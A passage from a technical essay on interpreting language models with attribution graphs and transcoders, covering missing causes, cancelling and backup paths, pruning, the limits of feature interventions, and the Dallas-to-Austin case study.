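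The local replacement model does include this path, because it contains all the features and their thresholds. If an experimenter removes the famous name in that model, the "can't answer" feature switches on. The path is missing only from the graph, so an analyst who suspects a particular feature can add it to the graph. But it is hard to know which of the tens of millions of inactive features to suspect.

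Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant inactive features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. This works when the analyst already has an alternative in mind. They also suggest removing active features one at a time and recording which inactive features switch on. That would need no prior guess, but it would miss a feature that either of two active features can suppress alone.

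Studying the fixed weights between features instead of a single prompt can also miss causes. Many of these weights are interference, and a natural way to remove them is to filter out weights between features that never fire together. This also removes real connections in which one feature always suppresses another, because those two features never fire together either.

### Which omissions the scores reveal

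The replacement and completeness scores measure only influence that has an edge in the graph, so leaving out other influence doesn't lower either score. The graph for "Aunt Sally" could score close to 1 because it traces the copied name cleanly from the token to the output.

| What is missing | Effect on the scores | How an analyst could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A cause unrelated to any feature in the dictionary | Lower | Look for large error nodes |
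| A cause that correlates strongly with a feature | Only slightly lower | Change that feature in the original model |
| The reason for an attention pattern | None | Trace the attention scores |
| A feature that something suppressed | None | Compare with a prompt on which it is active |

In the A and B example, a fairly good score is misleading. Edges depend on the size of a contribution, not its square, so the error would typically supply about a quarter of the output's input, and the output's completeness score would be about 0.75. The other three quarters would come entirely from the false edge from B, but an analyst would naturally take the score to mean that the graph explains that share of the output.

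In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), both scores rose with conversation length across 300 conversations of two, four or six turns. The reason isn't fully understood, but longer conversations may spread the computation over more features. A higher score on a longer prompt is therefore not good evidence of a more complete explanation.

The simplified diagrams in publications leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as those that recognise a prompt as a maths problem, to keep the diagrams readable. Such a feature can be a common cause of most of the nodes that remain. The researchers also do not measure how much of the behaviour the simplified diagram explains.

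When a graph lacks a node for a concept, even a careful analyst often cannot tell whether the model did not use the concept or the dictionary has no feature for it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chooses a rhyming word before it starts writing the line that ends with it. They found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the planned words.

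## Cancelling paths, backup paths and pruning

A feature can contribute to an output even if removing it leaves the output unchanged. This can happen even when the graph contains every relevant variable, because the feature may have two effects that cancel, or another feature may produce the same effect once the first is removed. Pruning adds to the risk of error because it deletes nodes and arrows that the full graph contained.

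### From independence to missing arrows

Causal discovery, which infers causal graphs from data, relies on two conditions that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines define in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. The first, the causal Markov condition, holds if each variable is independent of all other variables except its direct and indirect effects, given the values of its direct causes. In a chain A → B → C, for example, A gives no further information about C once we know B. The condition assumes that the graph contains every common cause.

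The no-cancellation condition holds if the only independences in the data are those the Markov condition implies. In the chain, A and C must therefore be dependent unless we hold B fixed.

Together, the two conditions let researchers infer much of a graph without experiments. Two variables have an arrow between them exactly when they remain dependent whichever other variables we hold fixed. The data also determine the direction of some arrows, but not all. For example, the data can't distinguish the chain A → B → C from its reverse, because both imply the same independence relations.

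Birth control pills are a standard example of cancellation. They raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which raises the risk too. If the two effects cancel exactly, taking the pill and having thrombosis are independent. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) notes that the data then fit a different graph equally well, with arrows from the pill and from thrombosis into pregnancy. A researcher who assumes no cancellation would miss that the pill and pregnancy each affect thrombosis, and would conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy.

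### Why determinism breaks the condition

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines also show that deterministic relations create extra independence. If A determines C completely, then C is independent of B given A, even if B is one of C's causes.

In a transformer, the residual stream after layer 5, taken across all positions, determines every later activation. Suppose a feature at layer 6 drives one at layer 7. Once we hold the layer-5 values fixed, neither feature can vary, so they are counted as independent and the rule for arrows deletes the arrow between them. The same happens to every other pair of later features.

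Attribution graphs avoid this problem because their edges are computed from weights and activations, not from tests of independence. But an analyst who concludes that a feature is not a cause because removing it has no effect is still assuming that no paths cancel.

### How common is near-cancellation?

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines prove that exact cancellation has probability zero in linear models if the coefficients come from a continuous distribution. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013) argue in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference* that this result helps little in practice, because a researcher with limited data can't distinguish a very weak correlation from none.

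They generated random graphs of ten variables, each connected to two others on average, with coefficients between −1 and 1. They then checked whether any correlation that should have been nonzero, with or without other variables held fixed, fell below a cutoff. This happened in nearly all graphs when the cutoff was 0.1, in about 90% when it was 0.01, and in about 70% when it was 0.001.

These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat. A graph counts as a failure if even one correlation is weak, and some correlations were weak only because a coefficient happened to be near zero. When Uhler and colleagues kept coefficients away from zero, the share of failures fell for sparse graphs but hardly changed for dense ones, where many paths can cancel. Unpruned attribution graphs have far more paths than any of these. They have no sampling error, but pruning thresholds and rounding still create cutoffs.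 Training doesn't choose weights at random, so the argument that cancellation would be a coincidence may not apply to a trained network.

### Two routes that cancel

Suppose a feature X has activation 1. It raises a feature M by 2, and each unit of M raises the output by 3, so this path adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the output. X also has a direct effect of −6 on the output. The total effect is zero, so removing X leaves the output unchanged.

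Both routes affect the output. Removing X while holding M at 2 raises the output by 6, and removing M while leaving X unchanged lowers it by 6. An attribution graph shows both routes, with an edge of 6 from M to the output and one of −6 from X.

A single edge can also hide a cancellation, because it sums all of a cross-layer feature's writes to the target. If the write at layer 4 adds 0.8 to the target and the write at layer 5 subtracts 0.8, the edge is zero. An analyst can find the cancellation by computing each layer's contribution separately.

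Pruning treats cancelling routes differently depending on whether it uses net or absolute influence. Suppose a third feature, W, adds 1 to the output, making it 6 − 6 + 1 = 1. Ameisen and colleagues use absolute influence, leaving the tokens aside.

| Feature | Change in the output when removed | Absolute influence |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.92 |
| M | −6 | 0.46 |
| W | −1 | 0.08 |

Pruning by net effect drops X but keeps M, so the graph no longer shows what caused M. Pruning by absolute influence at the default 80% threshold keeps X and M but drops W, even though removing W would change the output and removing X would not. Absolute influence is better for explaining how the output came about, while net effect is better for predicting how removing a node will change it.

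Many small edges can also matter together. Suppose a target has one incoming edge of 10, one of −9.8, and a hundred of 0.004 each. The small edges make up just under 2% of the total absolute weight, so a 98% threshold removes them all. But the two large edges nearly cancel, leaving 0.2, while the small ones add up to 0.4, so pruning removes two thirds of the target's net input.

Averaging over prompts can also hide effects. A feature that helps the right answer on half of the prompts and hurts it on the other half can have an average effect of zero, so researchers should also report effects prompt by prompt. *Causation, Prediction, and Search* quotes an invented medical example in which 67% of patients recover with or without treatment. Recovery is more common with treatment among men (67% against 56%) and less common among women (67% against 83%). *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness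 Assumption* (2026) studies similar cancellation across the values of a hidden variable instead of across paths.

### Two routes that back each other up

Suppose the output equals the larger of two features, u and v, both at 1. Removing either one alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Testing one feature at a time would suggest that neither matters.

An attribution graph may not show the backup either. A replacement model could correctly compute the larger of u and v for every input as u + ReLU(v − u), as v + ReLU(u − v), or as the average of these two formulas. When u and v are both 1, the ReLU terms are zero and drop out of the graph. The first formula then gives an edge of 1 from u and none from v, the second gives the reverse, and the third gives 0.5 from each. The first two graphs each omit a feature that could keep the output at 1 by itself.

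Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show how two kinds of test can expose such backups. One replaces a component's activation in the normal run with its value from a corrupted prompt. The other restores the component's normal activation in the corrupted run.

| How two components combine | Corrupt one in the normal run | Restore one in the corrupted run |
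|---|---|---|
| Both are necessary (AND) | Output changes | No change |
| Either is enough (OR) | No change | Output changes |
| Their effects add up | Output changes | Output changes |

Most circuit searches use only the first test. Searches that remove edges one at a time typically keep one edge of an OR pair, because the second becomes essential once the first is gone. Methods that estimate effects from gradients can miss both edges. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs only one edge from each OR pair, so choosing that circuit systematically omits the other. Running both tests solves this in principle, but their cutoffs have to match, or some additive pairs will look like AND or OR pairs.

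### When most single ablations do nothing

*Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) tested single features in public CLTs for two open models. In one task, of the kind described earlier, the model has to name the person who receives something. The Gemma 2 2B transcoder had an average of 5,190 active features per prompt and the Llama 3.2 1B transcoder had 4,188, counting a feature once for each position where it was active. Only about 185 of the Gemma features (4%) and 255 of the Llama features (6%) had any effect when substituted one at a time.

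They attribute this to redundancy and compensation, but two simpler explanations are possible. Swapping a feature's activation between the normal and corrupted prompts has no effect if the activation is the same in both, and very small effects can be lost to rounding.

Their comparison of pruning methods helps separate these explanations. Each method kept a fixed number of features per prompt. The table gives the KL divergence between the pruned replacement model's next-token probabilities and the original model's on the naming task. A value of 0 means the probabilities match exactly.

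| Ranking method | Llama, 50 kept | Llama, 200 | Llama, 800 | Gemma, 50 kept | Gemma, 200 | Gemma, 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of substituting one feature | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.32 | 0.87 | 1.29 | 1.18 | 0.70 |
| Relevance patching | 1.32 | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Gradient score | 1.33 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
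| Gradient score with pairs | 1.22 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.15 |

The gradient score multiplies the change in a feature's activation between the two prompts by the estimated effect of its writes. It adds these effects before taking the absolute value, so effects with opposite signs offset each other. Relevance patching is similar but replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different rule.

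With 800 features, the single-substitution ranking kept essentially every feature that had a measurable effect of its own and chose the rest more or less at random. It still did much worse than the gradient score, which means that many features with no measurable effect alone must matter together. Features whose activations did not change between the prompts can't explain the gap, because their gradient score is also zero. The result doesn't establish that the features back each other up, since each might instead make a tiny contribution that matters only in total.

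The pairwise version measures interactions directly, by taking how much of the behaviour two features recover together and subtracting what each recovers alone. This gives 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 for an OR pair and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for an AND pair. In the Llama transcoder, a feature for words that begin with J had an interaction of 0.156 with a feature for given names and −0.375 with a feature for "Jacob". The method raises the rank of features with positive interactions but ignores negative ones, so it does nothing to keep backups in the graph.

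The choice of threshold also changes the mechanism a graph shows. One feature in the study, which fires on the "and" between two names, was in the circuit with 100 features but not in the one with 50. The 100-feature circuits had a behavioural match of only about 0.35 on Llama and 0.4 on Gemma, where 1 means the circuit fully recovers the model's preference for the right name. With 800 features, the scores were about 0.76 and 0.9. A graph small enough to read may therefore omit most of what produces the behaviour.

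### Compensation after removal

The original model can also appear to repair itself. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that after researchers removed one attention layer, another layer's effect increased. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar but incomplete compensation for single attention heads across model sizes and families. The drop in performance after a removal then understates the component's contribution.

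Some of this may be cancellation. Suppose a component adds 5 to the output and also drives a second component that subtracts 2. Removing the first component lowers the output by only 3, because the second stops subtracting. This looks like repair, but no backup component has become active.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested this idea in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, using four open models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers gradually weakened and then reversed the signal in these neurons, and measured how 81 later directions responded. A backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, while standing opposition should shrink in proportion to the signal. Of the 81 directions, 68 responded reliably and roughly in proportion to the signal, with 52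 opposing the main neurons and 16 supporting them. Lines fitted to the responses at three signal strengths predicted the responses at strengths in between fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model.

The study shows that apparent repair can be a cancelling path that was active all along. It covers one task and one answer position, and the researchers chose the later directions because they were linked to words about truth and falsity, so backups that switch on could still exist elsewhere.

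An attribution graph can show a feature that opposes another path, because the opposing feature is active on the prompt. It omits a backup that is inactive on the prompt. It also omits compensation through normalisation, in which removing a component shrinks the residual stream and the rescaling then enlarges what remains. Ahmad and colleagues found that this compensation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked.

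### When a missing edge means a missing cause

If an edge is missing from a pruned graph, we know only that its score was low, so the analyst should check its weight in the unpruned graph. If that weight is zero, and the edge's terms for each layer and attention head are also close to zero, the source has no direct effect on the target in the local replacement model for that prompt, apart from any effect through attention patterns or normalisation. The source may still affect the target through other features.

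Showing that a feature played no part in the original model's output requires tests on that model:

- Remove the feature while holding the features it acts through at their normal values, one route at a time. This exposes effects that cancel.
- Remove it together with each suspected backup, and compare the result with removing the backup alone.
- Restore it by itself in a run on a corrupted prompt. This can reveal a feature that is sufficient but not necessary.

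If none of these tests changes the output, the analyst can reasonably conclude that the feature had no effect through the tested routes on that prompt. A broader claim would need many more tests. An average Llama prompt has 4,188 active features, which form about 8.8 million pairs. Chen, He and Mesgarani needed about 200 hours on one graphics processor for roughly that many runs, testing single features on 2,000 prompts. Testing every pair on a single prompt would therefore take about as long, and it would not cover inactive features or groups of three.

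The weights can help an analyst decide which combinations to try. Ahmad and colleagues measured how closely the direction that the main neurons write aligns with the directions that later components read. Later components with closer alignment tended to respond more strongly, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models.

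## What intervening on features establishes

An experimenter can edit a feature in either the local replacement model or the original network, but only edits to the original network give evidence about it. In the local replacement model, a feature's activation is a variable, and changing it shows only what follows from the graph's equations. The original network has no such variable, so the experimenter multiplies the feature's decoder direction by the desired change in activation, adds the result to the output of an MLP layer, and runs the later layers with that change in place.

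### Total, direct and path-specific effects

Suppose a feature X adds 1 to an output directly, 3 through a feature M and 2 through a feature N. If we remove X and let M and N respond, the output falls by 6, which is the total effect. If we remove X but hold M and N at their normal values, the output falls by 1, which is the direct effect. To find the path-specific effect through M, we remove X while holding only M at its normal value. The output then falls by 3 instead of 6, so the path through M accounts for the other 3.

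Path-specific effects don't always sum to the total effect. If M and N are redundant, holding either one at its normal value prevents the fall, so the whole effect is attributed to each path.

An edge in an attribution graph represents a direct effect. The explanations analysts draw from these graphs usually involve chains of several edges, so testing them requires measuring more than direct effects.

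### How circuit tracing edits a feature

Ameisen and colleagues test their graphs with a procedure they call constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, its MLP outputs and the activation *a* of the feature.
2. Choose a factor *k* by which to multiply the activation, and a range of layers in which to make the edit.
3. At each layer in the range, add (*k* − 1) × *a* × *d* to the recorded MLP output, where *d* is the feature's decoder direction for that layer.
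4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range fixed at these altered values and the attention patterns fixed at their recorded ones.
5. Let the layers after the range compute their own MLP outputs, and measure how later features and the final prediction change.

The graph predicts that multiplying the source's activation by *k* will change the target's pre-activation by (*k* − 1) times the edge. In the worked example of backward tracing, the edge was 0.8 and the target's pre-activation was 0.74. With *k* = −1, the pre-activation should fall by 1.6 to −0.86, which switches the target off.

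In the acronym example, Ameisen and colleagues used *k* = −1 on one group of features at a time. Suppressing the features for a word weakened the features for its first letter, as the graph predicted. Suppressing the features for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the "say DA" features.

The range of layers affects the result. Most of the influence of the "Analytics" features passes through "say" features at layer 13 and beyond. If the range covers those layers, their MLP outputs are fixed, so the edit can't change what the "say" features write. The measured effect therefore shrinks as the range extends toward the end of the model. For each group, the researchers reported the range that suppressed the output most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the test easier to pass than fixing the range beforehand would.

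Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range so that they can respond to the edit. It captures more of the indirect effects, but errors accumulate because it repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing individual edges.

An experiment on addition shows how specific the confirmed predictions are. When Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59, the graph has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, changing only the last digit, which supports the claim that the paths are separate. Suppressing the 9 instead gave 91. This is evidence against the explanation that the 8 came from adding the remaining digit to itself (9 + 9 = 18), because 6 + 6 = 12 should then have given 92.

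### Results that the method nearly guarantees

Ameisen and colleagues point out that, with attention patterns fixed, this kind of experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge. The experiment repeats the calculation that produced the edge. It adds a multiple of the source's decoder direction, sends it through the same fixed linear map and measures the result with the target's encoder direction. If the range ends at the target's layer, confirmation is guaranteed.

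Two incompatible graphs can therefore both pass their intervention tests. In the worked example, one graph explained the layer's output with a single feature along (1, 0.5) plus an error, and another with two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Removing the single feature from the layer's output lowers the target's pre-activation by 0.8, and removing the (1, 0) feature lowers it by 1.38. Each result matches the corresponding graph's prediction, so neither shows which features the layer uses.

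The indirect effects of an intervention are the informative ones. Suppose a graph implies that feature A excites feature B, B excites feature C, and C promotes a word. If an experimenter suppresses A, B will weaken almost automatically. The method does not guarantee that C will also weaken and the word will become less likely, because that depends on how the original model's layers respond to the change.

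### Side effects of an edit

Adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream changes the input to every feature whose encoder direction overlaps with it. Suppose the edited feature has decoder direction (1, 0), and another feature has encoder direction (0.6, 0.8). Raising the first feature's activation by 5 adds (5, 0) to the stream, which raises the second feature's input by 5 × 0.6 = 3. If that input was 2 below the second feature's threshold, the second feature switches on and may cause part of any change in the output.

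This overlap may be a real connection or interference. On ordinary text, the first feature might have an activation of 1 and raise the second feature's input by only 0.6, too little to turn the second feature on. The edit would then make the connection look important even though it plays no part in the model's normal computation.

The experimenter could avoid this side effect by adding (5, −3.75) instead, because 5 × 0.6 − 3.75 × 0.8 = 0. But that vector changes the second coordinate, which other features read. A stream with a few thousand dimensions and millions of features usually has no direction that only one feature reads.

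Large edits make side effects worse, and researchers often need large edits to see any effect. Ameisen and colleagues frequently set features to negative multiples of their normal activations because setting them to zero changed the prediction too little. In the acronym graph, suppressing the single feature in the "say A" group had only a minor effect at *k* = −1 but a noticeable one at *k* = −5. They suspect that their edits capture only part of each mechanism. That is plausible, since related features may make up the rest, but the same pattern would appear if the model hardly relied on the feature.

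### Activations the network never produces

An edit can put the network in a state that no input would produce. A transcoder feature's activation is never negative without intervention, so an edit with *k* = −1 takes it outside its normal range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, note that some experiments have multiplied feature activations by up to 15.

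Even swapping in values from real inputs can have this effect. Suppose all natural activations lie within a distance of 1 from the origin. If we take the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), we get (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues measured how far activations moved from natural ones under three common methods, including replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction. With each method, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ from each other.

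A departure is harmless if its direction has no effect on later layers, but harmful if it activates a pathway that normally stays off, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. How much this matters depends on whether the aim is to explain the model or only to control it.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already shown how this can happen with a network that copies its input x. Its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second is always 0. For an input of 1, the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). Suppose we replace the component along the direction halfway between the first two units with its value for an input of 5. The units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction seems to carry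 the input to the output, although only the third unit normally does.

They then looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small on a task that requires naming the person who receives something. They trained a single direction in the hidden neurons of one MLP layer so that swapping along it would make the model name the wrong person. The swap reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Swapping the entire hidden layer, which includes that direction, slightly increased the preference. Swapping along only the part of the direction that can affect the layer's output reduced the preference by 13.5%.

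Their analysis also helps explain why researchers can sometimes edit a fact at a layer that does not seem to store it. The edit may create a new pathway instead of changing the one the model normally uses.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations vary along directions that the next step ignores, so a direction can faithfully represent a variable and still have a component that the next step ignores. In their view, the effects that Makelov and colleagues found are facts about the geometry of representations.

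They support this by applying the test to the third unit of the copying network, which does carry the input. Without its ignored component, the unit's direction becomes (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test wrongly rejects the unit. But Makelov and colleagues rescale the shortened vector to length one, which gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes. The misleading direction also passes, because only one direction in this network affects the output, so the network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the distinction between its directions artificial, since a rotation of the hidden units exchanges their roles.

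The two sides also disagree about the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues point out that the swap changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they consider a null result. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so a single component that removes nearly half of the preference is important.

Swapping the entire layer gives the more important evidence about the model's normal mechanism. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes the same comparison and concludes that the network doesn't produce the effect by itself. The other remaining explanation is that the layer contains two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because similar pairs would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components.

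Transcoder features should be less vulnerable to this problem because training fits their decoder directions to the layer's natural outputs rather than to a chosen answer. Makelov and colleagues also found that directions in the residual stream, where transcoder features write, are less prone to it. But setting a feature to many times its normal activation could still activate a dormant pathway in a later layer.

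### Detecting the wrong pathway

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can detect such cases. A typical planted unit switches on only when a particular signal exceeds the highest value it reaches on any test prompt, so the pathways never affect the model's normal answers on those prompts. After an intervention, Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off and see whether the answer changed.

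Measuring how far edited activations are from natural ones did not reliably detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. In a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. The interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others.

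A better check reruns the intervention while keeping each neuron in later layers within the range it has on natural prompts with the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on unusual activity. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathways pushed individual neurons outside their ranges. When only the combination of neuron activations was unusual, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models.

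In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on activity outside these ranges. The figure was about 30% in one Qwen2.5-7B setting, where Liu and Chen deliberately kept the search away from the directions that carry the real signal. These results suggest that the problem is uncommon unless researchers search for directions by optimisation. But they don't cover transcoder features, and the check can miss unusual combinations.

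### How well graphs predict the effects of edits

In one of three broader tests, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's influence in the graph predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output or the size of its activation.

They also measured how removing each feature changed the activations of later features. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. This is good agreement, but part of it comes from direct edges, where the method nearly guarantees agreement. The test also used absolute values, so it doesn't show whether the graphs correctly distinguish excitation from inhibition.

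The most demanding test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, with attention patterns fixed in both, and compared their responses layer by layer. One layer after the change, the responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.8 would give the same error (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4), so the replacement model's response was about the right size but pointed roughly 37 degrees away from the original's.

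Over further layers, the predicted direction of the response became gradually less accurate, and its predicted size could become completely wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that fixed normalisation causes this, since the original model rescales its activations after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. Their graphs therefore predict effects much better over a few layers than over many.

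The success of the case studies doesn't necessarily contradict this, because their tests were usually less demanding. The researchers edited whole groups of features and checked whether the activations of other groups rose or fell. A graph can pass such a test even if its individual edges are inaccurate.

### A circuit checked by causal tests

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) used tracing only to propose candidates and then tested them in the original model. They studied how Pythia-1B predicts "is" or "are" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". Their tracing method multiplies each neuron's activation by a gradient in a locally linear version of the model, much as an attribution graph does. They added a few neurons found by another method and pruned the set to 18 neurons and one attention head.

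The model's average preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability, was 3.48. Replacing the circuit's activations with average values reduced the preference to 0.76, so the circuit is necessary for (3.48 − 0.76) / 3.48 = 78% of it. Replacing them instead with activations from the same sentence with the opposite subject number changed the preference to −2.29. Changing the subject itself changes it to −3.48, so the circuit is sufficient for (3.48 + 2.29) / (3.48 + 3.48) = 83% of that change.

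Replacing the values of the other neurons in the studied layers and positions with values from sentences with the opposite subject number left the preference at 3.54. These other neurons therefore probably carry little of the signal while the circuit is working normally, though some could still act as backups.

To find out which attention head a neuron's signal passes through, researchers measured the effect of swapping the neuron's activation, then repeated the swap while keeping one head's signal at its original value. The difference between the two results is the path-specific effect through that head. Most of the signal passed through a head in layer 15 early in training and through a head in layer 13 by the end, although the model was at least 94% accurate at both points.

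The circuit also worked on sentences from Wikipedia, where it was 73% necessary and 82% sufficient. But its sufficiency fell to 42% when an adverb came before the verb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The model still ranked the right verb above the wrong one in these sentences, so it must use other components, probably to read out the subject's number.

This is much stronger evidence than a traced graph alone, and it shows how far a tested circuit can be trusted beyond the prompts used to find it. But the study used neurons, so its result did not depend on a learned dictionary containing the right variables. Yao and colleagues also describe the circuit as only one route for the signal, since another head and neurons at the preposition carry some of it.

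### Why a successful test does not identify the mechanism

In *Position*, which lists unstated assumptions behind activation patching, Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu argue that "validation is not identification." A successful intervention shows that something changed. To conclude that a particular mechanism is responsible, a researcher also needs assumptions that rule out the alternatives. For example, steering with an SAE feature can show that the feature affects behaviour, but not that the SAE's dictionary matches how the model itself divides up its activations.

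Lin and Liu ask authors to state whether they are making a causal claim, list the assumptions it needs, test at least one of them, and explain what would follow if the assumptions failed. None of the 30 papers they examined had a section dedicated to such assumptions. Depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between coders, 19 to 26 of the papers used a validation score in place of an argument for identification.

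The audit is weak evidence for how common the problem is. The authors chose the papers deliberately rather than at random. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they would almost certainly have missed a dedicated section in the main text. They also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

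A smaller audit of ten papers did search the main texts. It also found no dedicated section, but six papers partly discussed their assumptions. The logical point doesn't depend on these counts.

### Separating two rival graphs

To choose between two graphs, an experimenter needs an edit for which they predict different results in the original model. Suppose that in one graph, X excites M and M excites the output. In the other, X excites both M and the output, but M has no effect on the output. Both graphs attribute to X a total effect of 6 on the output.

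| Edit in the original model | Chain | Separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Remove X | Output falls by 6 | Output falls by 6 |
| Remove M | Output falls by 6 | No change |
| Remove X, hold M at its normal value | No change | Output falls by 6 |

Either of the other two experiments can distinguish between the graphs, but removing X, the most natural experiment, can't. The same principle explains why changing the intermediate XOR result reveals a skipped step, and why removing two features together reveals a backup.

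Testing graphs with different features requires a different kind of edit. Constrained patching changes a layer's output, which tests how later layers use that output but not how the layer produced it. To test that as well, the experimenter should change the layer's input and let the original layer compute its response.

In the worked example, the experimenter can choose a small change to the input that should raise only the (1, 0) feature, by 1. The two-feature graph then predicts that the layer's output will change by (1, 0). The one-feature graph predicts a change by some multiple of (1, 0.5), or no change if its feature doesn't respond. If the output changes by (0.8, 0.4), the one-feature graph describes the layer better at that point. If it changes by (0.2, 1), both graphs are wrong.

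The edit should stay within the range of activations that occur on real prompts, and the experimenter should choose the layers and write down both predictions before making it. The predictions must differ by more than the method's usual error. That error is already substantial one layer after an edit and grows in later layers, so the best tests measure effects close to the edit and check whether an effect exists or which sign it has, not whether it is 20% larger than expected.

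## Whether different feature sets lead to the same mechanism

An intervention tests the features an analyst already has. An analyst can also check a graph by explaining the same behaviour with different units, such as a second dictionary or the network's own neurons, and seeing which conclusions hold in both explanations. A conclusion that holds for only one dictionary may be an artifact of that dictionary.

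### When agreement is evidence

Agreement between two methods is most informative when their errors are unrelated. Suppose each method gives a positive result in 90% of the cases where the network has an intermediate step and in 20% of the cases where it doesn't, and the prior probability of the step is 50%. One positive result raises the probability to 82%. A second raises it to 95% if the methods err independently, but leaves it at 82% if the second method always makes the same mistakes as the first.

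Graphs built from transcoder features and graphs built from neurons have fairly different flaws. Training can make a transcoder merge features, absorb one into another or skip a step. Neurons need no extra training and leave no error nodes, but a single neuron can mix several concepts. If a step appears in both kinds of graph, the transcoder's sparsity penalty is unlikely to have created it.

The two graphs aren't fully independent, though. Many of the most active transcoder features nearly copy single neurons, so the graphs may share some nodes. Most tracing methods also fix the attention patterns, so two graphs can agree because both omit the same cause. And two dictionaries trained on the same text can both merge two features that always occur together in it.

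Human labels are another shared source of error, because analysts usually know which steps they expect to find. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives machine-written labels for a graph of the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". One feature is labeled "capital (economics)" because it fires on the word "capital" in texts about loans and markets. An analyst looking for a "capital" step would probably include this feature, while one who went only by the label might leave it out. Two diagrams may therefore show the same named steps partly because their makers expected to find them.

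### From Dallas to Austin

The best-known test case is almost the same prompt, with "Fact:" added at the start. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin". The model could reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt with a CLT of 30 million features and found both routes. "Dallas" features excite "Texas" features, "capital" features excite "say a capital" features, and the two paths meet at "say Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

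They then inhibited one group of features at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. The answers also changed sensibly. With "Dallas" inhibited, the model named other state capitals, and with "say a capital" inhibited, it gave completions that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues had fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, so they could not adjust either to fit the results.

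To test the middle step most directly, they traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found California features. When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Later layers can therefore turn a representation of a state into the name of its capital. The swap doesn't show how much the normal answer depends on the Texas features and how much on the shortcut.

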